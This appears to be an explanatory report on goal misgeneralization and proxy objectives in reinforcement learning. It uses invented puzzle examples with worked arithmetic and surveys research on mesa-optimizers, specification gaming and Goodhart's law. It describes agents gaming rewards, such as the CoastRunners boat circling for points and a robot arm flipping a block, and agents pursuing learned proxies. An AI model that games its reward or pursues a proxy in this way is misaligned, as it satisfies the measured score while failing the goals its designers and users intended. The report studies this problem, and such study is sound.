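# Proxy objectives in a puzzle-solving agent: how learned heuristics that track reward in training fail in new situations

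## What is a proxy objective, and how does it differ from a badly written reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. A proxy objective is something other than the intended goal that the program can pursue and still earn a high score during training. Suppose a program practises on puzzles whose exit is always on the right. Heading for the right-hand wall then earns the same score as heading for the exit, whichever one the program learned to do. The difference appears when the exit moves to the left. If the program still makes its way skilfully to the right-hand wall, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. The program has kept its skills in the new situation but is pursuing the wrong goal, even though the score used to train it was correct.

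### How a puzzle solver learns from reward

In a sliding-block puzzle on a six-by-six board, each block slides only along its own row or column, and the agent must move a red block out through a gap in the wall at one end of its row. At every step, the agent observes the board and slides one block. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a move, here a neural network that takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. After each move, the environment gives a numerical reward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent solves the puzzle or reaches a step limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training adjusts the network so that moves that led to a high return become more likely.

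In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents in a maze received +1 for reaching a goal object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. An agent that reaches the object on its third step receives −0.1, −0.1 and +1, for a return of 0.8. An agent that takes eleven steps has a return of 0, and one that never reaches the object has a return of −20.

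Most methods also discount later rewards, meaning that they give them less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that has passed, so the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the return of the three-step episode is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62 instead of 0.8, and that of the eleven-step episode drops from 0 to about −0.30. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions even when the designer wrote no penalty for slowness.

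An agent trained on a single board could memorise the moves, so designers train on a large family of boards, each called a level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as one setting of everything the designer lets vary in the environment, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. Training draws levels at random from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and standard methods look for the policy with the highest average return over those draws. Levels that never come up in training don't affect this average, however badly the policy would do on them.

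A distribution shift is a change between training and deployment, either in the levels the agent encounters or in how the environment works. For example, moving the gap from the right wall to the left changes the levels, while showing the agent the board in different colours changes how the environment works.

### Intended goal, proxy objective and behavioural objective

The training reward correctly scores the intended goal, which in this case is a red block that has left the board through the gap. A proxy objective is harder to pin down because nobody writes it down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example, a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, a function that gives 1 for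 reaching something red and 0 otherwise is identical. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two functions reward different routes, and an agent with a perfect training record might follow either.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal as a reward function that makes nearly the same behaviour optimal as the true goal does in most training situations, but radically different behaviour optimal in some new ones. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is "go to the corner". A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing level, meaning that an agent can pursue the proxy as well as possible there and still score badly on the intended goal. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible return on the intended goal in that level and the return it gets. If the cheese is worth 1,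 a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the corner is empty.

An agent's behavioural objective is the goal it appears to pursue, inferred from what it does. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Taken literally, this definition gives everything an objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore say that a system has a behavioural objective only if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behaviour. "It brings the red block to the right-hand wall" meets this condition because it predicts what the agent will do on boards nobody has tried yet.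 The condition does not settle whether the network stores such a goal internally, which is disputed.

### Three failures on the same board

An agent that leaves a puzzle unsolved may have gone wrong in one of three quite different ways.

The reward may have been wrong. A designer gives 1 point for solving a board, but worries that an untrained agent will almost never do so by luck, and so adds 0.1 points for every block moved. An agent that slides a single block back and forth for 200 steps gets 20 points. An agent that solves the board in 15 moves gets 1.5 points for the moves and 1 for the solution, a total of 2.5. Under this reward, sliding the block back and forth is a much better policy than solving the board, and a good learning algorithm will find it.

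An agent may fail on new boards because its skills break down, which is a capability failure. Suppose the reward is 1 for a solved board and 0 otherwise, and the agent reliably solves the training boards. The new boards use colours that the network has never processed, so its outputs turn to noise and it pushes blocks against each other until time runs out.

Alternatively, the agent may have kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. The reward is again 1 for a solved board, but every training board had its gap on the right. On a new board with the gap on the left, the agent clears the row efficiently, in a dozen moves, then slides the red block against the right-hand wall and leaves it there.

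The last two agents both score 0, so their scores don't distinguish them. For this reason, Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed plotting robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective, instead of treating it as a single number. More robust capabilities are then desirable only where the objective is robust as well. Mikulik acknowledges that performance on the training objective is an obvious measure of robustness as a single number, but neither of the two axes has an equivalent measure.

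*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the contrast in a single agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a correct order, which changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot knew the order, and the agent did well by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, which was a capability failure. When they left the view alone but swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its recent rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so in this environment the agent's competence made the result worse.

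Koch and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent agent can do only bounded damage, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can score arbitrarily badly on the true reward. This compares only the worst cases, and bounded damage can still be serious, as in their example of a self-driving car that fails to brake.

The line between a goal failure and a capability failure is less sharp than the puzzle suggests. In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues look for a policy that acts in a goal-directed way but earns low reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. Suppose that getting the red block out on the left takes a manoeuvre that never came up in training. If the agent that parks on the right can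 learn the manoeuvre from a few practice boards, it has a goal failure. If it has to start almost from scratch, Shah and colleagues would call the case a capability failure, however purposeful the parking looks.

They describe their definition of capability as provisional, but later work has kept the requirement behind it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes robust capability under the shifted conditions in its formal definition, which rules out failures due to incompetence alone. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that parts of the earlier formal work define only loosely how little reward counts as failure. This matters little for a puzzle that is either solved or unsolved.

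### The boat that circled for points

The best-known example of a wrong reward comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the race and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

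*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gives the boat as an example. Another example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

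The boat and the agent that parks at the right-hand wall both do something pointless with evident skill. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check the training reward when they fail. The boat's reward was excellent, while an agent pursuing a proxy objective scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Koch and colleagues explain this difference in the later version of their paper.

The two problems also need different fixes. A reward for finishing the race would have removed the boat's incentive to circle. Rewriting the puzzle solver's reward wouldn't help, because it is already correct on every board, including the boards with the gap on the left that the agent never saw. The designer has to change the levels or the way the agent learns. The boat's problem could also be noticed during training, because a replay showed it circling, whereas the puzzle solver's training episodes look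 flawless.

The word "proxy" causes confusion because writers on faulty rewards use it for the reward that the designer wrote. In the literature on reward hacking, a common name for the boat's kind of failure, an agent optimises a proxy reward that differs from the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports a formal test: the pair is "hackable" if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy reward but strictly lower on the true reward. The bonus for moved blocks is hackable by this test, because the shuffler earns 20 points and the solver earns 2.5. In this report, a proxy objective is one that forms during training under a correct reward, and it is not written anywhere in the designer's code.

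Some cases fall between a proxy objective and a badly written reward. A designer may reward a stand-in for the real aim that works on all the training levels and misleads only on new ones, and Koch and colleagues accept that the outcome can then resemble goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, which makes a training set with every gap on the right a specification error. For puzzles, it is more practical to use the narrower meaning of specification, which covers only the reward, because it distinguishes fixing the reward from changing the training levels.

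### How the failure got its name

Hubinger and colleagues first described the problem in terms of mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside the model. Such a model is "pseudo-aligned" if its internal objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not across the situations it may meet later. They used "proxy alignment" for cases where the internal objective is a stand-in for the training objective. They illustrated it with two robots that clean well in training. One maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, so it scatters the dust again when it has the chance. The other maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums up the soil of a potted plant.

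Informal discussion of such worries goes back at least to 2016, but the terminology took some years to settle. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and introduced "objective robustness" for the wider question of whether any agent's behavioural objective stays aligned with the objective it was trained on. In 2021, Koch and colleagues presented what they described as the first explicit demonstrations of objective robustness failures in deep reinforcement learning, including an agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level. The later version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, adopted Rohin Shah's suggested term, "goal misgeneralization", to avoid confusion with faulty rewards.

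Shah, Krakovna and colleagues used the same name in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), but said the failure can occur with any learning system, not just in reinforcement learning. Brown and Young have since widened the question to "goal generalisation", or what we can predict from an agent's training history about the goals, wanted or unwanted, that it will pursue in new environments.

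The change of name also made the concept less closely tied to mesa-optimizers. Shah and colleagues do not require an agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one, and Koch and colleagues explicitly state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization. The sliding-block agent might use only reflexes, such as "slide the red block right if the way is free, otherwise move whatever blocks it", with no search in its network, and it would still end up against the wrong wall. A search inside the network does not guarantee the failure either, since its objective may be the intended one.

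## How can "move many pieces" and "finish quickly" track the reward, and how do they fail?

A small invented puzzle illustrates how two heuristics, "move many pieces" and "finish quickly", can earn a perfect score in training and fail afterwards. The puzzle has four pieces, each either on or off its target, and it is solved when all four are on target. Moving a piece switches it between on and off, so moving it twice puts it back where it was. There are only 16 possible starting boards, so the numbers are easy to calculate, and they come from arithmetic alone, not an experiment.

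No published study seems to have found exactly these heuristics in a trained agent, though one may exist. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a closely related puzzle, a "bit-flipping" environment in which each action flips one digit in a row of zeros and ones, and the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until the row matches a target row. With four digits, this is the four-piece puzzle. The paper studied how agents learn when success is rare. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 digits, and the paper's modified version could solve rows of 50. The starting and target rows were drawn at random, so every pattern could come up in training. The illustration here starts from a much narrower set of boards, which lets a proxy earn the full reward.

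### Moving many pieces

In the first version of the puzzle, the agent makes up to four moves and may stop earlier. It scores 1 if the board is solved when it stops and 0 otherwise. Every training board starts with all four pieces off target, so the only way to solve it is to move each piece exactly once. An agent that moves as many different pieces as it can therefore scores 1 on every training board. The pieces must be different because moving one piece four times leaves the board unchanged. An untrained agent can easily find this habit by chance, since four random moves will involve four different pieces in 24 cases out of 256, or about 9 percent of the time.

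Now suppose each piece starts off target with probability 1/2, so all 16 boards are equally likely. Moving every piece puts the off-target pieces on target and the on-target pieces off, so the habit solves only the board where all four start off target, or 1 level in 16. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to move each piece has the same overall success rate. On any board, exactly one of the 16 subsets of pieces is the right one to move, so this agent solves each kind of board 1 time in 16.

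| Pieces off target at the start | Number of boards | Solve rate when moving every piece | Pieces off target afterwards | Solve rate when moving a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 4 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 3 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 6 | 0% | 2 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 1 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 6.25% |

The failure is clearest on boards with one piece off target. These need only one move, but the agent makes four and leaves them three moves from solved. It solves none of them, fewer than an agent acting at random would. Across all 16 boards, both agents solve an average of 1 in 16, so the average doesn't show that one of them is acting systematically. The problem would be easier to miss with a smaller shift. If each piece started off target with probability 0.9, the agent would still solve 0.9⁴ of the boards, or about 66 percent, and might look like a slightly unreliable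 solver.

Scoring the agents on the proxy itself shows the difference. An agent that moves every piece scores 4 out of 4 on every board for different pieces moved, while the coin-tossing agent averages 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly scored trained maze agents, giving each policy a point the first time the mouse reached the corner. They never used this score in training, and they took the results as a sign that the policies had kept enough skill to pursue the corner in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere.

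The agent's behavior also depends on what it observes. To move every piece once, it has to know which pieces it has already moved, either from memory or from marks on the board. An agent that saw only the current positions couldn't tell whether it had put three pieces on target itself or found them there. With only the fourth piece off target, it would probably move that piece, as it had learned to do at the end of a training episode, and solve the board. It might then keep moving pieces and undo the solution, because in training the fourth move always ended the episode and the agent never had to learn to stop.

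If the designer had added a reward for every piece moved, the agent's habit of moving many pieces would be a fault in the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, warns against rewarding subgoals because a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. In the four-piece puzzle, the agent is rewarded only for solving boards, as the chapter recommends, yet it still gets the full reward when it relies on this habit.

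A more carefully designed bonus wouldn't help either. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they depend only on changes in a score attached to each position. A designer could add 0.1 whenever a piece reaches its target and subtract 0.1 whenever one leaves, so that shuffling a piece back and forth would earn nothing. But on boards that start with every piece off target, each new piece the agent moves also earns 0.1, so this reward fits the proxy and the intended goal equally well.

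The closest example of this habit in a trained agent comes from an experiment summarised in *Institutional AI* (2026), in which an agent learned to chop trees in a grid world. At first the agent was too unskilled to chop too much, so faster chopping always brought more reward, and it learned to chop as fast as it could. It then cut down the whole forest and went through long periods without reward before it found a sustainable strategy. The two cases are only partly similar, because the tree-chopping agent changed its own situation by getting better at chopping, while the four-piece agent fails because somebody changes the starting boards. The tree-chopping agent also kept learning, so it eventually recovered.

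### Finishing quickly

The rules are slightly different for the second heuristic. Solving the board earns 1, each move costs 0.1, and the episode ends only when the board is solved or after nine moves. Training boards again start with all four pieces off target. Since every move changes the number of off-target pieces by one, a solution always takes an even number of moves. Solving the board in four moves gives a return of 0.6, six gives 0.4, and eight gives 0.2. An agent that runs out of moves gets −0.9.

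Shorter episodes therefore always score higher in training. An agent that aims to end the episode as soon as possible will make the same four moves as one that aims to solve the board in few moves, so the two can't be told apart by their training scores.

If we add an exit button that ends the episode and counts as one move, the hurrying agent presses it and scores −0.1. A solver scores 0.6, so the hurrying agent's regret is 0.7. The unchanged reward function still ranks the two outcomes correctly, but solving the board is no longer the fastest way to end the episode.

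This example assumes that the agent can tell what the button does. No training board had an exit, so a network that had learned only which piece to move next might ignore the button or press it by accident, and an accidental press would not be evidence of its goal. The failure is more plausible in an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions or has seen similar buttons in other tasks.

### When leaving is the right choice

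Even a deliberate early exit does not prove that an agent has the wrong goal. Suppose that an agent solves the board in four moves with probability p and otherwise uses up all nine. Its expected return from trying is

0.6p − 0.9(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.9.

Leaving at once returns −0.1. Trying is better only if 1.5p − 0.9 is greater than −0.1, so p must be above 0.8/1.5, or about 53 percent. An agent that solves 40 percent of boards expects −0.3 from trying and does better by leaving, even if it pursues exactly what the designer rewards. An agent that solves 90 percent expects 0.45 from trying, so leaving returns 0.55 less.

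The threshold is about 73 percent if the agent's successful attempts take eight moves instead of four. It drops to about 36 percent if the agent can make four moves, check the board and leave with the fifth move when it has failed, because a failed attempt then loses only 0.5. Interpreting an agent's departure therefore requires knowing at least its solve rate on boards without an exit. Even an agent that solves most boards might leave because it underestimates its chances, which would not be evidence of a different goal.

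The size of the step penalty also matters. With a penalty of c per move, the basic threshold is 8c/(1 + 5c). At 0.01 per move, an agent scores more on average by trying if it succeeds more than about 8 percent of the time. At 0.2, it must succeed more than 80 percent of the time. Above one third, even a perfect solver scores more by leaving, since 1 − 4c is then less than −c, so the reward would be badly written if the designer wanted solved boards.

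Gao (2021) works through the same effect in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. A robot moves around a three-by-four grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, and one move in five goes sideways by accident. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the best policy is to take a long, safe route to the good exit. When the penalty is between about 0.09 and 0.43, the robot should take the shortest route and risk falling into the bad exit. Above about 1.63, it should generally head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. If each step earns a positive reward, however small, the robot should never leave. The robot has the intended goal in every case, because Gao calculates the best policy for the reward as written.

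### Where the hurry comes from

Designers have good reasons to penalise delay. In one exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it doesn't get better at escaping. This is probably because its return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favour getting out sooner. The chapter describes a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

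*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a minimum-time specification. If every step brings the same negative reward and the episode ends at the goal, the agent does best by reaching the goal as soon as possible, even without discounting. When simulated and industrial robot arms had to reach a target, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with more detailed rewards that guided them towards it, even when judged by those detailed rewards. A step penalty is therefore a sensible choice as long as reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. Even with this penalty, agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban sometimes take extra time before they act.

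Discounting also favours speed, but it gives an agent no reason to exit early. Suppose the four-piece puzzle has no step penalty, a reward of 1 for solving and a discount factor of 0.9. A solution on the fourth move is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one on the eighth move is worth about 0.48. Shorter episodes again score higher in training, so "end the episode quickly" is as good a proxy as before. But exiting and failing both earn 0, so trying is better for an agent with any chance of success. The 53 percent threshold no longer applies, and it is much harder to explain an early exit as a weak solver maximising its expected reward.

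The step penalty has this effect because an episode that ends stops accumulating rewards. Another exercise in the textbook chapter covers adding the same constant to every reward. This doesn't change which policy is best in a task that goes on forever, but it can reverse the incentive in a task with episodes, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. If the designer of the four-piece puzzle added 0.2 to the reward for each move, raising it from -0.1 to 0.1, a solution in four moves would return 1.4 and one in eight moves 1.8. The best policy would be to waste four moves and then solve the board just before time ran out.

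### Agents that learned to quit

Among trained systems, the closest example to the hurrying agent comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In one popular method, a second network estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Some versions use log D, which is never positive because D is at most 1. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that such methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends. When every further step has a negative reward, the agent has an incentive to end the episode early, apart from any incentive to copy the expert.

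Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in five small grid worlds. In two of them, the agent could end the episode early only by reaching the goal, and in one of those it first had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Agents with negative rewards can learn such tasks, and in the simpler worlds they did so even when D was fixed at 0.5. The reward was then about −0.69 at every step, so it gave no information about what the expert would do. The agents learned to complete the task only because completing it stopped the penalty.

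In the other three worlds, an episode could also end without success. In one, the agent was supposed to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red one was open. Another had four doors, any of which ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In the last, touching a patch of lava ended the episode. The agents with negative rewards settled on policies that fell short of the task in these worlds, which Jena and colleagues attribute to a bias towards ending early.

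This isn't goal misgeneralization, because the extra endings were there during training and the agents did well by a learned reward that itself favoured quitting. Getting the four-piece version of the failure would require training an agent under a correct reward in worlds with a single ending, then adding the other endings. The experiment does show that pressure to finish can be enough, without any other guidance, to produce behaviour that looks like solving the task.

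A reward that is always positive can just as easily produce the opposite bias, because an agent may avoid finishing to keep collecting it. Jena and colleagues calculate that, with an idealised judge that rewards each expert move and gives nothing for other moves, alternating forever between expert and other moves earns more reward than finishing the task whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1.

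*DERAIL* (2020), a set of simple diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair that detects both biases. In each task, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode in the second. An algorithm that always ends the episode early does well only in the second task. Testing it on that task alone would give what *DERAIL* calls a "spuriously high" score, just as the training boards without an exit give the hurrying agent a perfect record.

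### Side-effect and instrumental alignment

Moving many pieces and finishing quickly both track the reward, but the causation runs in opposite directions. Hubinger and colleagues call a model side-effect aligned if pursuing its own objective directly causes the training objective to increase on the training distribution. They call it instrumentally aligned if increasing the training objective directly causes its own objective to increase, so that it pursues the training objective as a means to its own. One of their two example cleaning robots maximises sweeping and is side-effect aligned, because sweeping cleans the floor. The other maximises collected dust and is instrumentally aligned, because cleaning the floor is the easiest way to collect dust.

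"Move many pieces" is an example of side-effect alignment, because moving four different pieces solves the board in training. "Finish quickly" is an example of instrumental alignment if the training objective is a solved board, because solving the board ends the episode. Strictly, the training objective in that version is the whole return, which includes a penalty of 0.1 per move, so a shorter episode also raises the return directly. The definitions allow for such mixtures. In the general case, some third factor increases both the proxy and the training objective, and here that factor is solving the board. A simpler example is a piece that clicks whenever it lands on its target. Putting pieces on target causes both the clicks and the solution, so an agent that maximised clicks would do well in training as long as it could not move a piece on and off repeatedly.

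Which changes are dangerous depends on whether the proxy causes solved boards or results from them. Moving many pieces fails when it no longer produces solved boards, and a different set of starting positions is enough to cause this. Finishing quickly could still track the reward after that change, since the agent would still have to solve the new boards to end the episode early. It fails when there is an easier way to end the episode, even if every starting position is familiar.

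Hubinger and colleagues define these terms only for mesa-optimizers, so the terms would not strictly apply to an agent that moves every piece by reflex, with no internal search, although the causal description of its behaviour would be the same. Whether the agent searches matters more for the exit, because a searching agent could find and exploit it without practice.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes suboptimality alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well only because of a limitation. In one of its examples, a model can achieve its objective through a simple strategy that happens to suit the designer or a complicated one that doesn't, and at first it has learned only the simple one. The same would be true of a hurrying agent that had not yet learned what the exit button did. It would keep solving boards in four moves, with the button in plain view, until it learned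 that one press would end the episode sooner.

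## Under what conditions do a proxy and the reward come apart?

The proxies of moving many pieces and finishing quickly fail after different changes to the puzzle, but Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for any failure of this kind. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but much less, or even negatively, in the new situation.

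### Two prerequisites

The training levels must be varied, and the proxy must correlate with the intended goal on those levels. An agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise a sequence of moves and fail when the levels change, which is a capability failure. Without the correlation, the agent could not earn a high return in training by pursuing the proxy instead of the goal.

The four-piece puzzle barely meets the requirement of varied training, because every training board starts in the same position. A network could memorise "first piece, second piece, third piece, fourth piece". To teach real skill, a designer would have to vary something else, such as where the pieces stand or what blocks their way, while still starting all four off target. The coin-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues studied trained on levels with new obstacles and enemies each time, but the coin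 was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to handle varied layouts, but it also learned the proxy of heading for the right-hand end because the coin never moved. Advice to train on varied levels is therefore of little use unless it specifies which features should vary.

The two conditions don't guarantee that an agent learns a proxy, because an agent that pursues the intended goal also earns the full return in training. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of the same network's parameters that score equally well on the training data but differently afterwards. Which setting training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency to learn some solutions before others, and on chance, such as the network's random starting values. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows both outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which will occur. Langosco and colleagues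 call their own conditions weak, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. In 2026, Brown and Young still treated predicting an agent's goal from its training history as an open question, and they chose a deliberately simple setting to study it.

### Why a positive correlation is not enough

A correlation also depends on how the agent behaves while someone measures it. Suppose that an agent in the four-piece puzzle decides by coin toss whether to move each piece, on a board with k pieces off target. It moves two pieces on average, with a variance of 1, and solves the board 1 time in 16. Whenever it succeeds, it has moved exactly k pieces. The covariance between the number of pieces moved and success (1 or 0) is therefore k/16 − 2/16. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 1 and √15/16, gives the correlation:

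(k − 2)/√15 ≈ 0.26(k − 2).

The table compares this correlation with the solve rate, pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ, as the agent's probability p of moving each piece rises from 1/2 to 1.

| Pieces off target (k) | Correlation at p = 1/2 | Solve rate at p = 1/2 | Solve rate at p = 3/4 | Solve rate at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 6.25% | 31.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 6.25% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 6.25% | 3.5% | 0% |
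| 1 | −0.26 | 6.25% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0 | −0.52 | 6.25% | 0.4% | 0% |

With three pieces off target, the correlation is positive because a successful attempt moves three pieces, one more than the average. An agent that begins to move more pieces does better at first. Its solve rate peaks at 10.5 percent when p is 3/4, falls below the original 6.25 percent when p passes about 0.92, and reaches zero when it moves everything. The correlation measured at the start correctly predicted the effect of a small change in behaviour but not of a large one. The correlation also changes as p rises, reaching about −0.28 when p is 0.9.

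A low correlation can be just as misleading. When all four pieces are off target, the correlation is only 0.52, even though moving every piece always solves the board. If the agent moves every piece every time, neither the number of pieces moved nor the result varies, so the correlation is undefined. The relevant test for an agent that pursues a proxy well is how the best policies for the proxy perform on the intended goal, which can't be inferred from a correlation measured on less skilled behaviour.

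### Goodhart's law

The three-piece board is a small example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, about measures that become targets, to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern, and notes that attempts to state the law mathematically are recent.

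*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which apply to puzzle solvers. In "extremal" Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the correlation held, as when an agent goes from moving three pieces to moving four. In "causal" Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which tend to be good because being informative makes an answer both longer and better, so lengthening an answer does not itself improve it. Similarly, a coin is at the right-hand wall because the designer put it there, and running to the wall does not make a coin appear.

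In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimising a proxy harder reduces the true reward, using small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward fell below an earlier peak, though this percentage depends on the environments and rewards they chose to sample.

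They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All the possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. A policy's return depends on how far along that direction it lies. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid increases both. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimisation reaches more faces, so there are more turns at which the true reward could start to fall.

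The consequences also depend on how wrong the proxy can be in rare cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are, with long tails favouring the strong form.

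*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the correlation between a proxy and the true reward relative to a base policy, which is some existing behaviour that the designer has in mind. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

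In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars were supposed to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy was average speed. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter travel times. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five of their environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without restraint produced a lower true reward than the base policy did.

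Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how well a policy trained on such a proxy will do:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy, and it is 0 when the two are identical. The theorem covers single steps rather than whole episodes, but it applies to the puzzle if choosing which pieces to move counts as one action.

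On the board with three pieces off target, with the coin-tossing agent as the base policy, r is 0.26. A cautious agent that chooses each set of pieces with probability proportional to its size moves 2.5 pieces on average, 0.5 more than the base policy, and its χ² is 0.25. The formula guarantees a solve rate of at least 7.8 percent, and the actual rate is 9.4 percent. For an agent that always moves all four pieces, the proxy gain is 2 but χ² is 15. The right-hand side of the formula is then far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the agent never solves the board.

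In both the Karwowski and Laidlaw experiments, the agent was trained on the wrong reward, whereas the puzzle solver's reward is correct. On boards with all four pieces off target, moving more pieces is always better, so training the agent harder on those boards never pushes it past the point where moving more pieces helps. It fails later, when it applies what it has learned to boards where moving more pieces isn't better. A useful condition for goal misgeneralization therefore has to compare how the proxy relates to the reward on different boards.

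### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide such a condition. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. In symbols, with R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy and V for the expected return of policy π on level θ:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. The analyst chooses C, the threshold above which a shortfall counts. When C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. When C is larger, some levels may belong to neither, because proxy-optimal policies can fall short there, but by no more than C.

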